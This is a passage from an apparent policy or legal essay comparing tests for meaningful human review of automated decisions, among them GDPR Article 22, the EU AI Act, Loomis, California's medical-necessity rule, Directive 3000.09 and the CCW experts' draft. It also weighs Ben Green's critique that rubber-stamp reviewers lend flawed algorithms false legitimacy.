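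The conference ended on 21 November without opening treaty negotiations. Governments extended the experts' work through 2027 and 2028, and the group is due to recommend in 2028 whether the resulting instrument should be binding, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was still open (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

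### What each test requires

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | To change the decision | Enough to change it | All relevant data |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To disregard or reverse the output and stop the system | Training and competence in oversight | The system's limits and help in interpreting its output |
| UK Act of 2025, with the regulator's guidance | To go against the recommendation | Enough to assess it | The recommendation and other relevant factors |
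| *Loomis* | To depart from the score | That of a judge | Warnings about the score, and independent reasons for the sentence |
| California's rule on medical necessity | To make the decision | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | The treating doctor's view, the patient's history and circumstances |
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgement over force, and means to deactivate functions | Training | Understandable controls and system status |
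| The CCW experts' summer 2026 draft | To change the mission or deactivate the weapon | Enough to assess legality and ethics | Enough to anticipate the weapon's effects |

None of these tests sets a minimum time for judging a case. A reviewer who must consider all the relevant data needs enough time to read it, but someone would have to measure how long that takes.

### Sixty approvals an hour

Suppose a reviewer approves 60 recommendations an hour, or 480 in an eight-hour day, and has never refused one. If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a day's recommendations contain no mistake is 0.99^480, or about 0.8 per cent, so she has almost certainly approved something she should have refused. But if the machine is wrong only once in 100,000 cases, she would meet a mistake about once in 208 working days, and we could infer little about how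 carefully she works from the fact that she has never refused a recommendation.

If she handles benefit claims in the EU, her decisions probably count as solely automated. She may have the authority to refuse, but she has had no visible influence on any result, and a minute is rarely enough to consider all the relevant data. Her decisions would probably count as automated under the British test too, unless she could show that she had assessed individual files, for example by asking claimants for documents before approving. *SCHUFA* suggests that if an outside company supplied the recommendations, the company may have made the decisions.

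She would find the AI Act easier to satisfy. From December 2027, her employer could meet many of its duties by training her, giving her authority to override the system and supporting her in using it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 states how often she must use that authority. A regulator could argue that oversight is ineffective if it never catches a mistake, but would need evidence that there were mistakes to catch.

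Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each case. If she were a judge in Wisconsin, she could follow every score and still comply with *Loomis* if she gave adequate independent reasons each time, but she could hardly do that for 60 defendants an hour. If she were a doctor denying treatment in California, she would need to consider each patient's history and circumstances as well as hold a licence. A regulator could compare the minute she spent with the time it takes to open and read a medical record. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. If she were approving dismissals, a court that read "AI alone" literally might accept her click as human participation.

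When a person uses software to help approve military targets, Directive 3000.09 may not cover the software, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. That exclusion could leave out the intelligence agents that worry Davidovic. Even where the directive applies, its standard of "appropriate" human judgment gives little basis for finding that the person exercised too little.

The experts' definition could create a similar gap, since a system that needs her approval to attack does not attack without human intervention. The chair partly addressed this by recording that the definition depends on what a system can do. A weapon with a fully autonomous mode would therefore be covered even if she approved every shot, but software that only recommends targets would not.

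### Green's criticism and the best reply

Ben Green argues that people cannot perform the oversight that policies require. If he is right, this reviewer is typical rather than unusually careless. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others try to make human involvement meaningful, for instance by giving officials training or explanations. He applies his criticism to all three kinds.

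*Loomis* illustrates his point that oversight can lend legitimacy to a flawed algorithm. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but let judges keep using it because they were supposed to take those doubts into account. If nobody can show that judges do this well, the warnings make the program look safer without improving any sentence. An agency can also avoid rules against solely automated decisions by adding a person whose involvement is hard for outsiders to examine.

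Green's alternative would make institutions, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify the algorithm and its proposed oversight. The public could then review that justification, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve it before the agency adopted the system.

The best reply is that a rule can protect people without assuming that reviewers are good at catching errors. When a court finds that human involvement was only a token under Article 22, the affected person gains rights that the organisation had tried to avoid, including the right to contest the decision. The finding does not amount to approval of the system. These rights protect the woman whose payments go into her sister's account even if the program has passed every public review, because no review of the whole program could have considered her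 bank's letter. People can also improve on a machine when they have important information that was not available to it, as the experiments on overrides found.

This reply works well for Article 22 and the British test, although a claimant must first find out that a machine was involved and then get evidence of how the reviewer worked. It is much weaker for Article 14 and Directive 3000.09, which treat a person's ability to intervene as a safeguard in itself. Green's criticism is strongest against these two, because an organisation can provide the training, controls and authority without ever showing that anyone uses them successfully.

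Institutional review has its own weaknesses. Directive 3000.09 already includes something like Green's first stage, since senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons after considering their design and testing. But they do so without public approval, and much of the evidence is likely to be secret. Institutions also need staff, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, even though the Senate bill would give that office more to check.

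The two approaches can work together if the law makes organisations prove that their reviewers are effective. An employer could plant mistakes among the recommendations a reviewer checks, then publish how many of the mistakes and how many correct recommendations she rejected. If she approved all the planted mistakes, the employer could no longer count her as a safeguard, and the people affected would still have the right to a proper human review.
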